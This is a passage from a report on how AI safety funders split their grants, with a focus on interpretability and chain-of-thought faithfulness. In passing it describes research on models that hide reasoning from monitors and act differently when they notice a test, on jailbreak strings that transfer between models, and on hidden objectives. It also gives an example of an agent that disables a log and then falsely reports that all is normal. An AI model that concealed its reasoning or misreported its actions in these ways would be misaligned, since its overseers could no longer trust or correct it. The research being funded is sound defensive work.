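Awards from the 2025 call are hard to identify because recipients don't always say which call funded them. One possible example is Coefficient Giving's $270,000 grant to Sarah Wiegreffe, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. The grant's subject fits the call well, but the university's April 2026 announcement, *UMD's Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*, does not link the grant to the call.

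Wiegreffe is testing whether any task difficult enough to be dangerous will also be too difficult for a model to do without writing its steps down. Many researchers assume so, and much of the current interest in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which supervisors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, rests on that assumption. Even if it is true of current models, it may not be true of later ones. A model that once needed 200 words of working to plan something might eventually do so without writing anything for a supervisor to read.

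Her team will give models increasingly difficult problems and measure how much written reasoning each one requires. They will then limit how much of that reasoning a supervisor can see and look for the point where supervision begins to fail. This is more informative than sorting tasks by whether they need reasoning, because it could show how quickly the safety margin shrinks from one model to the next.

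The project also covers encoded reasoning, in which a model hides intermediate calculations in its choice of words or style, so that a supervisor reading the fluent text would miss them. To prevent this, Wiegreffe plans to disable certain pathways inside a model during training so that it has to write out its steps to solve complex problems. Such training would require access to the model's internals, but the grant belongs with chain-of-thought faithfulness because its purpose is to find out whether written reasoning can be relied on.

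### One interpretability project in the first 27

Schmidt Sciences announced its first safety projects on 11 February 2025. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes the aim as better technical methods for testing and evaluating language models. The average award was about $370,000. Grantees could also get computing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and API access to OpenAI's models. API access mainly helps with black-box work, so a team that wanted to look inside a model would have needed the computing to run an open-weight one.

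Agents were by far the most common subject on Schmidt Sciences' project list, appearing in 12 of the 27 titles. Three other titles contain "mechanism" or "mechanistic", but the descriptions suggest that only one of those projects is about interpretability.

In their project on test contamination, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zürich will use mechanistic interpretability to tell real capability from memorized test questions, according to Schmidt Sciences' short profile *Mrinmaya Sachan*.

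A black-box researcher can attack the same problem by rewording the questions and seeing whether the score drops. But the score might also drop because the new wording is harder, or because the model's skill is real but fragile. White-box researchers could instead compare the model's internal activity on questions it has certainly seen with its activity on new questions of the same kind, find components that are active only on the seen questions, and switch them off. If scores then fall on the old questions but not on the new ones, the model was probably relying on memory. The profile doesn't say whether Jin and Sachan will do this, but some test of that sort would give their project an advantage over rewording.

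The second project with "mechanism" in its title belongs to Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who also sits on OpenAI's board. He is studying adversarial transfer, which the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* explains as the tendency of attacks developed for one AI model to work on others. An attack could be a string of odd characters that gets a chatbot to answer a harmful request. Surprisingly, the same string can work on another company's model, which has different weights.

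Zico Kolter, funded by Schmidt Sciences, says he will train a collection of language models that differ in chosen respects, then measure how far attacks transfer between them. If transfer is common between models that share training data and rare between models that share only a design, the data is the likelier cause. This is a good search for a mechanism in the ordinary scientific sense, but it counts as "none of these" because it can succeed without anyone examining a model's internal activity. Kolter will have the weights of every model he trains, so he could add a white-box study later.

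Anna Leshinskaya, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, leads the third project, "Mechanistic Cognitive Alignment for Morally Guided Decision-Making". Schmidt Sciences' *Anna Leshinskaya* describes a plan to analyse how people and AI systems make moral decisions, using an automated annotation tool and a method called Bayesian program learning. The method searches for a short program that reproduces a set of observed decisions. It scores each candidate by Bayes' rule:

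P(program | decisions) ∝ P(decisions | program) × P(program)

The first term on the right is larger for programs that match the decisions better. The second is usually larger for simpler programs, which stops the search from settling on a long list of special cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether to break a promise, and a program with two rules ("keep it unless someone would be hurt; then count how many") matches 93 of the answers. People can read that program, and it might predict the model's next answer quite well. But it describes only the model's behaviour, and the network could be reaching the same answers in a different way. Nothing in the description suggests that Leshinskaya's team will check the program against the network's internal activity.

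The first cohort therefore includes one applied interpretability project, or 4% of the list, with no basic projects and none on chain-of-thought faithfulness. Some of the remaining 24 may also involve white-box work. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, reports on a project by Bo Li of the University of Illinois on how much access to a model evaluators need, which could easily lead to work on the model's internals. "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations" could also involve searching a model's weights. Even if both were interpretability projects, the share would rise only to 11%.

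The amounts are a bigger unknown because Schmidt Sciences did not publish them for each project. Jin and Sachan might have received 2% or 10% of the $10 million.

### Projects on written reasoning at Schmidt Sciences

The second group of Schmidt Sciences projects is closer to interpretability. It concerns inference-time compute, the calculation a model does while answering a question. Reasoning models do more of it by writing out intermediate steps. Schmidt Sciences listed 19 such projects in June 2026 and had added another by September.

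Five of the 20 are about whether people can rely on those written steps:

- "A Dual-Framework for Grounding AI Reasoning: Measuring Faithfulness via Code Execution and Debugging"
- "Faithfulness and Safety of Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning"
- "Improving the Legibility of Inference-Time Reasoning for Scalable Oversight"
- "Quantifying, Attributing, and Improving Faithfulness in Chains of Thought"
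- "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?"

Schmidt Sciences partly invited this concentration. Its call for these projects, *AI Safety Science*, gave chain-of-thought faithfulness as an example of a suitable problem.

Legibility and faithfulness are separate properties, and a monitor needs a model's reasoning to have some of both. A model could reason faithfully in a shorthand that nobody can follow, or write a clear and persuasive explanation that had no influence on its answer. In the second case, a supervisor might be worse off than with no explanation.

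The fourth title probably refers to work by Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon. Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* says that they aim to improve models' explanations of their step-by-step reasoning. One simple way to measure faithfulness is to remove a step from the reasoning and see how much the model's confidence in its answer changes:

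effect of step i = P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except i)

If the effect is close to zero for nearly every step, the answer apparently didn't depend on the text. The test can fail when an essential fact appears twice, because removing either mention alone changes nothing. Attribution, the second word in the project's title, is even harder because it requires some account of where an unfaithful explanation came from.

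The project on latent reasoning may come closest to ordinary interpretability. A model that reasons this way feeds its internal activity back in as the next input instead of putting each step into words, so a supervisor has no text to read. To check whether an explanation is faithful to this process, researchers would have to examine the activity itself. The project still counts as chain-of-thought faithfulness under the counting rule, because that is its stated purpose.

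Two other projects deal with written reasoning, but neither mainly studies whether that reasoning matches the process behind the answer. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when and why language models show "motivated reasoning", the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) is one of the few announcements to include an amount. Atlas Wang's team at the University of Texas at Austin is working on models that have supposedly "unlearned" sensitive information. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* explains that the information may be gone from the final answers but still appear in the reasoning. Both projects are useful to anyone who reads a model's reasoning. Someone with a looser definition could include Caliskan's and count six projects.

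"Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models", for example, may involve interpretability work, although this isn't clear from the title. The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is watching. Similarly, an AI model may behave well only because it has noticed a test. Researchers could study this without examining the model's internals, by making a test look more or less like one. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper on the same subject, took a white-box approach, using linear probes to find internal activity related to test awareness in several open-weight models. The researchers then steered the models towards or away from that awareness and measured how often they complied with harmful requests and conformed to stereotypes.

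Awareness of a test affected behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every model behaves better under test and adjust the results by a fixed amount. Nothing connects the paper to the Schmidt Sciences grant. If the grantees use similar methods, their project is applied interpretability, although this isn't clear from its name. The same could be true of "Causally Grounded Inference-Time Intervention for Robust Model Alignment", if the intervention is a form of steering.

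Counted cautiously, this group therefore has five projects on chain-of-thought faithfulness, none that are plainly basic or applied interpretability, and at least two that might be. Only one amount is published, so a count in dollars isn't possible.

### Fellowships, and the awards from 2026

Schmidt Sciences also supports individual scientists through AI2050, a fellowship programme with a much wider remit than safety. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships* reports that the 28 fellows in the 2025 group share more than $18 million over three years, or roughly $640,000 each on average, which is well above the average in the first safety cohort. One of the seven senior fellows is Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist who wants to build a scientific foundation for explainable AI. His work looks more like basic interpretability than anything on the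 two project lists, but someone who checked only the safety programme would miss it.

Another fellow, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, is developing ways to audit models for hidden objectives. One team will build models with sophisticated concealed behaviour and then develop tools to find and remove it, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. This resembles the red-team and blue-team contest that Schmidt Sciences describes for its interpretability work. But an auditor can look for a hidden objective by questioning the model, studying its training data or examining its internals, so the fellowship counts as applied interpretability only if Gleave's tools examine the model's internals.

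The 2026 fellows offer less interpretability work. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, describes projects by several of its members among that year's 28 fellows. Francis Bach is designing an external auditing layer that judges an AI system's actions from observed behaviour and controlled tests, which is close to the opposite of interpretability. Sahar Abdelnabi is working on trust between AI agents, and Bernhard Schölkopf on models that learn cause and effect by experimenting, neither of which is an interpretability project.

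The most relevant awards would be those from the two 2026 calls, especially the interpretability pilot, but Schmidt Sciences had listed none on its home page by late November. It may well have chosen the recipients already. Caliskan's university announced a "2025" award in April 2026, so a delay of several months between decision and announcement would not be unusual. For now, the pilot can be judged only by the text of its call.

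These lists also omit some of the work that Schmidt Sciences helps fund. It is one of many backers of the Alignment Project, whose first 60 awards UK AISI has announced separately. Because the backers pool their money, no award there reflects Schmidt Sciences' preferences alone.

### The AI Safety Fund paid for tests and monitors

The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants. It gave an update on the first in November 2024, but a full list of those grantees is hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two projects completed in the first half of 2025. Both projects almost certainly belong to the first round, because the Forum didn't announce the second until December.

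SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a black-box test with 322 questions about practical problems that come up in a virus laboratory, including original micrographs and photographs. Developers want to know when their models can look at a picture of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong, because that ability could help a legitimate scientist or someone trying to make a weapon. Nemesys Insights produced a similar black-box test for bacterial threats, with about 1,000 prompts arranged along the steps an attacker would have to take.

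The eleven grantees in the second round shared more than $5 million. They received at least $450,000 each on average, somewhat more than the first Schmidt Sciences projects. The Frontier Model Forum published the project titles but not the individual amounts. Most of the projects concern dangerous uses of AI in biology or computer crime, or the behaviour of AI agents. For example, the California Institute of Technology is working on software that detects disguised biological threats. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools, and the University of Toronto is studying how agents in a group punish each other for breaking rules.

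No title mentions interpretability, and the title of Apollo Research's project, "Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents", names a different approach. Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. A black-box monitor is typically another language model that reads an agent's messages and actions and flags anything that looks wrong. If a coding agent disables a log file and then reports that everything went normally, the monitor can compare the action with the report without access to the agent's weights.

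Apollo has also worked on mechanistic interpretability, but here it chose a black-box monitor, which suits a fund whose main concern is deployed models. Both Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences wanted white-box methods to compete with black-box ones, and every improvement in monitors like Apollo's makes that harder. A probe that outperforms today's monitors could lose its case for funding as soon as someone designs a better monitor.

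Nobody outside the fund knows how many interpretability proposals it received, so the lack of interpretability projects among its eleven winners doesn't show that reviewers rejected the subject. If interpretability made up 10% of the applications and the reviewers were indifferent to subject, the chance of no interpretability project winning would be about 0.9¹¹, or 31%. At 25% of applications, it would be about 4%. The real share was probably low, since none of the fund's calls listed interpretability as a subject. The lack of interpretability projects was therefore most likely due to the wording of the calls, and the reviewers may never have received a good interpretability proposal.

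### Comparing the lists

| Award list | Entries | Basic or applied interpretability | Chain-of-thought faithfulness | Share, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, April 2022 | 24 | 6 (probable) | Unknown | At least 25%, if the six are right |
| Schmidt Sciences, first cohort | 27 | 1 | 0 | 4% |
| Schmidt Sciences, inference-time compute | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25% |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

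Across both Schmidt Sciences lists, one of the 47 projects (2%) is on interpretability in the strict sense. Including chain-of-thought faithfulness raises the share to 13%. The choice of definition matters more here than doubt about how to classify any single title. Schmidt Sciences had barely entered the field before its 2026 pilot under the strict definition, but under the wider one it had already made a sizeable commitment to chain-of-thought faithfulness.

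The comparison with Open Philanthropy's 2022 round is rough, because the two funders had different aims and because it counts recipients in one case and projects in the other. Schmidt Sciences wanted better tests in its first cohort and mostly received proposals for them. But the gap between six in 24 and one in 27 is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in priorities.

Schmidt Sciences is unlikely to have copied Open Philanthropy when choosing its first cohort. It announced those projects at about the time Open Philanthropy's 2025 call came out, so it must have chosen them without seeing the results of that call. The funders did have at least one personal connection, since a version of the programme's web page reproduced by Granted AI, a commercial directory of grants, lists a senior programme officer from Open Philanthropy on the advisory board. Even so, most of the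 projects were on agents and evaluations, with hardly any of the basic interpretability that Open Philanthropy had been funding. The AI Safety Fund's list resembles Open Philanthropy's even less. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund broadened AI safety research mostly by funding other subjects, which did little for interpretability researchers whom Open Philanthropy had turned down.

The public awards overlap only on written reasoning, and the order of events there is unclear. Caliskan's and Wiegreffe's awards both became public in April 2026. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy had asked for work on models that reason in text, and Schmidt Sciences chose its projects on inference-time compute later that year or soon after. By then reasoning models were in wide use, and whether to believe what they wrote was an obvious question for any safety funder.

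## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides, and what its grant tables show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves most decisions about Jaan Tallinn's money to a changing group of evaluators, and an applicant needs to excite only one of them. In theory, this helps research that the largest funder has overlooked. The fund publishes detailed grant tables, which show real support for some unusual theory, but little for groups that work only on interpretability, and none for them in 2025.

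### How opinions become amounts

In the S-process, every evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve normally slopes downwards, because a group's first $100,000 may keep it open while its tenth $100,000 pays for something less urgent. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much to defer to each one.

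Software then simulates the evaluators taking turns to give away $1,000 at a time. On each turn, evaluator j picks the applicant i with the highest value of

vⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the amount that applicant i has received so far from everyone, and vⱼᵢ is the value that evaluator j puts on the next dollar. The turns continue until the evaluators run out of money. Tallinn can adjust the results before they become final.

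Suppose that two evaluators, Ana and Ben, control $300,000 each and give it away in steps of $100,000. They rate the first, second and third $100,000 for each of three applicants on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Applicant | Ana's ratings | Ben's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability group | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Policy institute | 5, 4, 3 | 10, 8, 6 |
| Training programme | 4, 3, 1 | 9, 7, 3 |

Ana starts with the interpretability group (10), and Ben with the policy institute (10). Ana's best remaining option is the interpretability group's second $100,000 (6). Ben now prefers the training programme's first $100,000 (9) to the policy institute's second (8). Ana gives her last $100,000 to the policy institute (4), because she rates a third payment to the interpretability group only 2. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the training programme (7).

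The three applicants each end up with $200,000. The interpretability group got its whole grant from Ana, although Ben thought funding it was worthless. If the fund had required both evaluators to approve, the group would have received nothing. If it had averaged their ratings and spent the same $600,000, the group would have received $100,000 and the policy institute $300,000.

Ana also needs Tallinn's confidence. If he let her direct $100,000 and Ben direct the other $500,000, the interpretability group would again get just $100,000.

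In the example, Ana gave nothing to the training programme, but she rated it well above zero and might have supported it if Ben hadn't. The columns in the fund's tables show who paid, which is only a rough guide to who approved, so a zero is weak evidence that a panel disliked an applicant.

Since 2024 the fund has used a "synthetic mean" evaluator, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone's. It directs some of the money, so an applicant whom many evaluators like a little can get a grant even if none of them strongly favors it. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

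The curves have become more flexible. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that evaluators in 2021 could set only the value of the first dollar, the point where more money became useless, and the bend of the curve between them. Applicants could gain by asking for too much, because a distant end point kept the whole curve high. By 2024, evaluators could build a curve from straight segments, which let them show that a group urgently needed $100,000 but had little use for more.

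### Grants before the round, and grants with a condition

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people, whom it calls speculators, budgets for quick grants between rounds. They had about $20 million between them in early 2025, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. An applicant needs one of these speculation grants to be sure of a place in the main round, and over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one.

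Speculation grants count towards the final amount. If an applicant has already received $Y and the round recommends $Z, it gets a further max(0, Z − Y). If speculators grant more than the evaluators later recommend, the applicant does not have to return the difference. In 2024, for example, a philosophy laboratory at the Australian National University received $480,000 in speculation grants, but the evaluators recommended only $32,000.

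Speculators have a reason to anticipate what evaluators will think. Suppose a speculator with a $200,000 budget spends $50,000 on a grant, and the evaluators later judge that it did as much good as $33,000 spent as effectively as the round's best dollar. If Tallinn sets a multiplier of three, the speculator gets $99,000 in new budget and ends with $249,000. One speculator is enough to get a strange project into the round, but a speculator who keeps choosing projects the evaluators dislike will have less to give next time, so money gradually moves towards speculators who share the evaluators' tastes.

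Under matching pledges, which began in 2025, Tallinn pays only as the applicant raises money from others, at a matching rate the applicant chooses. Timaeus chose 0.75, so it had to raise about $275,000 by the end of September 2026 to collect its full $206,000 pledge. FAR.AI chose 0.25 and would have to raise nearly $2.9 million to collect $719,000. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the algorithm because it counted the good that the outside money would do.

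The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it wants the pledges to diversify funding and make its grantees' finances more robust. The pledges may well do that for a group with several interested donors. But a group that nobody else will fund can't collect a pledge, and the S-process is supposed to help this kind of group.

### Which panels paid

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million across 88 entries. Six of its twelve evaluators were on the Main Track panel, and three each were on the Freedom and Fairness panels. The fund created the two smaller panels in 2024 because, according to its *S-Process Tracks*, freedom and fairness tend to have champions on only one side of politics, and a consensus process can neglect both. Every panel can still fund any eligible applicant.

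The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, but the track directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the Main Track's $14.97 million. The Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator, so he apparently relied on the three Freedom evaluators far more than the fund had planned.

That choice affected several groups doing interpretability or related theory. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars, and small differences are due to rounding.

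| Round and recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Decode Research | 86 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 133 |
| 2024, Simplex | 5 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 74 |
| 2024, Timaeus | 343 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 343 |
| 2024, Apollo Research | 224 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 251 |
| 2024, FAR.AI | 313 | 11 | 21 | 37 | 383 |
| 2025, Timaeus | 80 | 195 | 0 | 1 | 276 |
| 2025, FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
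| 2025, PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| 2025, six agent foundations groups | 634 | 691 | 0 | 342 | 1,667 |

PIBBSS supports researchers who study intelligence using ideas from fields such as biology and physics. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, usually without reference to any existing AI model. The six groups here are the field-building network AFFINE, the laboratory CORAL, and those led by Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor.

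PIBBSS is the clearest example of a grant that depended on champions. Almost all its money came from the Freedom Track, and it received nothing from the synthetic mean. Timaeus's 2025 grant followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, but in 2024 its entire grant had come from the Main Track. A research group can therefore stay in the tables while its supporters change completely.

FAR.AI's 2025 grant, by contrast, came mostly from the synthetic mean, which supplied nearly three quarters of it. This suggests that many evaluators liked FAR.AI but few ranked it at the top. Simplex, which studies how language models represent predictions about what comes next, also owed nearly all of its small 2024 recommendation to the synthetic mean. Without it, Simplex would have had only the $45,000 it had already received from speculators.

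The Fairness Track funded only one of the interpretability specialists and agent foundations groups in the table, giving FAR.AI $170,000 in 2025. It had much less money than the other tracks, and its evaluators were looking for projects that help disadvantaged people.

### Interpretability's share

Almost every grant in the 2024 and 2025 tables is for general support, which counts as interpretability funding here only if the recipient does nothing else. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), only Simplex and Decode Research meet that condition. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can look up and test the features that SAEs have found. No recipient in the 2025 table clearly meets the condition.

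The second half of 2023 is easier to classify because the table includes grants to individuals. Eight grants have "interpretability" or "model internals" in their names. They total $529,100 and range from $1,000 for "Hiremath Interpretability Tools" to $116,500 for "Shard Theory Model Internals". The table combines the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own recommendations with those of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with different evaluators and mostly the same donor (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Lightspeed made all eight grants. The S-process itself recommended $9.16 million in that round, none of it for a project named for interpretability.

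| Round | Total recommended | Interpretability only | With mixed organisations | Agent foundations | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | $18.78 million | 2.8% | 20% | 4.8% | 23–26% |
| 2024 | $19.01 million | 1.1% | 11% | 0.5% | 40–46% |
| 2025 | $34.33 million | 0% | 7% | 4.9% | 31–45% |

The "mixed" column also counts the full amount of each grant to seven recipients with a substantial interest in interpretability: Timaeus, FAR.AI, Apollo Research, PIBBSS, the Alignment Research Center, Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and MATS, which trains new safety researchers. These figures are generous upper limits, because most MATS trainees in any year work on something else, as do many FAR.AI staff. A reasonable guess for interpretability's true share in 2025 might be 2% or 3%, but the table isn't enough to determine it.

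The lower policy figure covers organisations that work mainly on policy, law, governance or advocacy. The higher one adds three that try to influence the public and officials by other means: the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of how AI might develop; Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has moved from mathematics to public warnings about AI. Someone else might classify organisations differently and change a figure by several points. Even so, policy received at least four times the maximum that interpretability could have received in 2025.

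The decline in interpretability funding is less certain than it looks. The fund doesn't publish a list of unsuccessful applicants, so Decode and Simplex may not have applied in 2025. Losing Lightspeed also removed the small grants to individuals that made up all of the 2023 figure. Funding for the mixed organisations rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $2.5 million in 2025, but their share fell because the total round grew much faster.

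There appears to be no public grant table yet for 2026, although the fund had expected to announce its main results in September.

### Does the procedure favour unusual research?

The fund, which calls its evaluators "Recommenders", says that the S-process generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that every Recommender is excited to fund. In 2025, for example, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 even though at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation.

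Some evaluators also try to diversify funding by looking for unusual applicants. Zvi, who sat on the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025, asked which organisations the rest of the field would find hard to understand and fund, and rated those more highly. METR, which tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost out under this approach. Zvi admired its work but thought it could easily raise money elsewhere.

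Agent foundations seems to have benefited. It got $1.67 million in 2025, and the research is abstract enough that many funders would struggle to judge it. But lone enthusiasts don't fully explain the result, because the synthetic mean gave agent foundations nearly 10% of its money, about twice the share that the Main or Freedom Track gave. So the average evaluator in this group found the work fairly attractive, though it may have been unusual elsewhere.

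The same point helps explain interpretability's low share of the funding. A procedure that rewards enthusiasm can fund only what its evaluators are enthusiastic about, and none of the nine evaluators who let the fund publish their names in 2025 is known mainly for mechanistic interpretability. Perhaps they assumed that Open Philanthropy and the AI companies would fund it. If so, the low share would be a reasonable response to the largest funder's priorities, but an interpretability researcher whom Open Philanthropy had rejected would still have nobody to argue for their work.

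Lack of time works against unusual applicants too. In 2024 each evaluator had well over 100 applications. Zvi read most of them once, looked at a few documents, and felt most confident when a trusted person was involved or had vouched for the project. Zvi wrote that "hell yes," this favoured insiders over outsiders, and that deliberate efforts to correct for it were probably not enough. Zvi also found it hard to back "a bunch of abstract math" on the small chance that it would change the world.

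The number of proposals grew from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026. One 2026 evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that applications were so long that evaluators often relied on AI summaries. Another agreed with the criticisms. The fund's staff replied that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals and could divide up the rest. They also argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications.

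The critic's more serious complaint was that the curves did not always match what evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, that evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. The critic suspected that several people had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults, which could systematically distort the results. If evaluators misunderstand the software, the grant tables reflect their views less accurately than the precise figures suggest.

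*SFF is very suboptimal* also raises the problem of overlap with Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations that it fully funds and support ones that it won't. The critic thought that the fund's evaluators paid too little attention to this, partly because the software doesn't make it obvious. An evaluator who judges an applicant excellent might unknowingly give it money that only replaces a grant from Good Ventures. The critic still considered the fund substantially beneficial, and guessed that its choices achieved over half of what a better system could do with the same budget.

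An application that reaches the evaluators has a good chance of being funded. The 2025 table has 88 entries, so nearly three quarters of the roughly 120 proposals seem to have received money. An unknown interpretability researcher will probably have more trouble finding a speculator than persuading the evaluators.

### Ties between evaluators, speculators and applicants

The field is small, and many of the people who judge applications also work for organisations that apply. Two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which received a recommendation for $1.6 million. In past rounds, the fund has barred evaluators from funding applicants with which they had declared a conflict of interest. The 2025 table is consistent with that rule, because only $46,000 of MIRI's total came from the Main Track and the rest came from the Freedom Track.

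Such a rule can't correct for shared tastes. MIRI largely created the field of agent foundations, and people who spent years at MIRI will naturally see more promise in the field than others do. The Main Track gave $251,000 to Eisenstat's programme, which receives half of its grant through MIRI. This isn't improper, and the Freedom Track and the synthetic mean also supported Eisenstat. But interpretability groups weren't comparably represented among the named evaluators.

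The speculators have similar connections. The fund names 18 of the roughly 40, and at least five of those have worked at MIRI: Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Critch designed the speculation system with Oliver Habryka, another speculator, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure received a $1.3 million recommendation in 2025. Several speculators, including Soares and Zvi, have also served as evaluators. The fund excludes their ratings when it calculates how well their own speculation grants turned out, so they can't reward themselves, but they can still reward friends who think as they do.

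### One donor and a growing interest in policy

The S-process spreads judgement among many people, but Tallinn was the only donor in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. He or the fund's advisers choose the speculators. He also helps choose the evaluators, decides how much influence each will have, and can change the final amounts. A change in his interests or fortune would therefore change the whole system.

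Tallinn can also make grants without the evaluators. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Tegmark's group at MIT, for which the S-process would have recommended $223,000. The group works on mechanistic interpretability among other things, so this grant may have done more for the subject than the eight Lightspeed grants combined. Tallinn knew Tegmark well, as both had helped found the Future of Life Institute, the other donor in that round. In comments on *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn attributed the American focus of his giving partly to "path-dependency". When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it was in the San Francisco area or Oxford, so he found his collaborators there.

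Policy groups have gained the most from the fund's growth. Even by the narrower definition, they got about $4.3 million in the second half of 2023, $7.5 million in 2024 and $10.6 million in 2025. One reason for urgency in 2024, according to Zvi, was that governments would soon settle the main lines of AI regulation. The two special panels probably helped as well, because policy institutes can address their topics more directly than interpretability researchers can. The Freedom Track is about preventing AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track is about using AI to help people who have little power.

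The trend may not continue. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced new eligibility rules in 2026, partly to keep "advocacy" from taking a large share of the money. But it isn't obvious that interpretability will benefit. To diversify its grants, the fund added separate 2026 rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each.

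The fund has used a special round to promote a technical subject before. In 2024 it distributed $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. These are devices in AI chips that could enforce limits on how people use the chips. A round of that size for interpretability would have been many times larger than the fund's total grants to interpretability specialists that year.

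Lightcone Infrastructure has drawn on its earlier work on the S-process to build a rival system, Lightcone Commons. It lets several donors share the cost of a grant and defer to evaluators they trust, without committing money in advance. The first round of grants has already been decided. If the system attracts donors whose interests differ from Tallinn's, an interpretability researcher might need to convince only one evaluator trusted by any of those donors.

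## Longview Philanthropy: public grant reports and private funds

Longview advises rich donors and makes grants from its own pooled funds. According to Longview's 2025 job advertisement *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, staff who find a promising AI project choose between a private fund, a public fund and a direct recommendation to a donor. Donors get a written case for each recommended grant, the best case against it and numerical predictions of its results. Many of the recommendations are not public, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, and of the pooled funds that support AI work, only the one open to everyone has published its grants.

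That fund began in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, proposed it, asked Longview to choose the grants, and wrote the grant reports for the first year. In November 2023 Longview took full control and renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund. A project had to meet Longview's usual standards and have a case that many kinds of donors could understand. Longview also preferred projects that would benefit from having many donors instead of one.

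The first grant round, described in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), distributed $175,000 among four recipients. The only technical AI grant was $70,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, mainly to support graduate students and other alignment researchers.

### Two grants to the same Harvard group

In August 2023 Longview recommended $110,000, about a fifth of the second round, for interpretability research by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, two professors at Harvard University. According to Giving What We Can, it based the recommendation on "excellent reviews of their prior work". Longview expected most of the money to go towards a computing cluster and graduate students or postdoctoral fellows. Its staff had asked other researchers about the pair's work, met the two professors, and considered whether their plans would advance the kind of interpretability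 that might reduce catastrophic risks.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that Longview's internal documents almost always discussed the case against a grant, but the public reports did not. He accepted much of the blame on behalf of his employer, Giving What We Can, which had written the public reports.

Wattenberg and Viégas wanted to find the models of the world that neural networks build. For example, a network that learns the board game Othello from lists of moves can develop an internal representation of the board without being shown one. They also planned to build tools for other researchers. Their most ambitious hope, according to Giving What We Can, was a dashboard showing how an AI system represents its user and itself.

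One way to build such a dashboard would be to train a probe for each belief. Suppose a probe for "the user is a child" gives the model's internal activity a score of s = w·h + b. The dashboard could turn that score into a percentage with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

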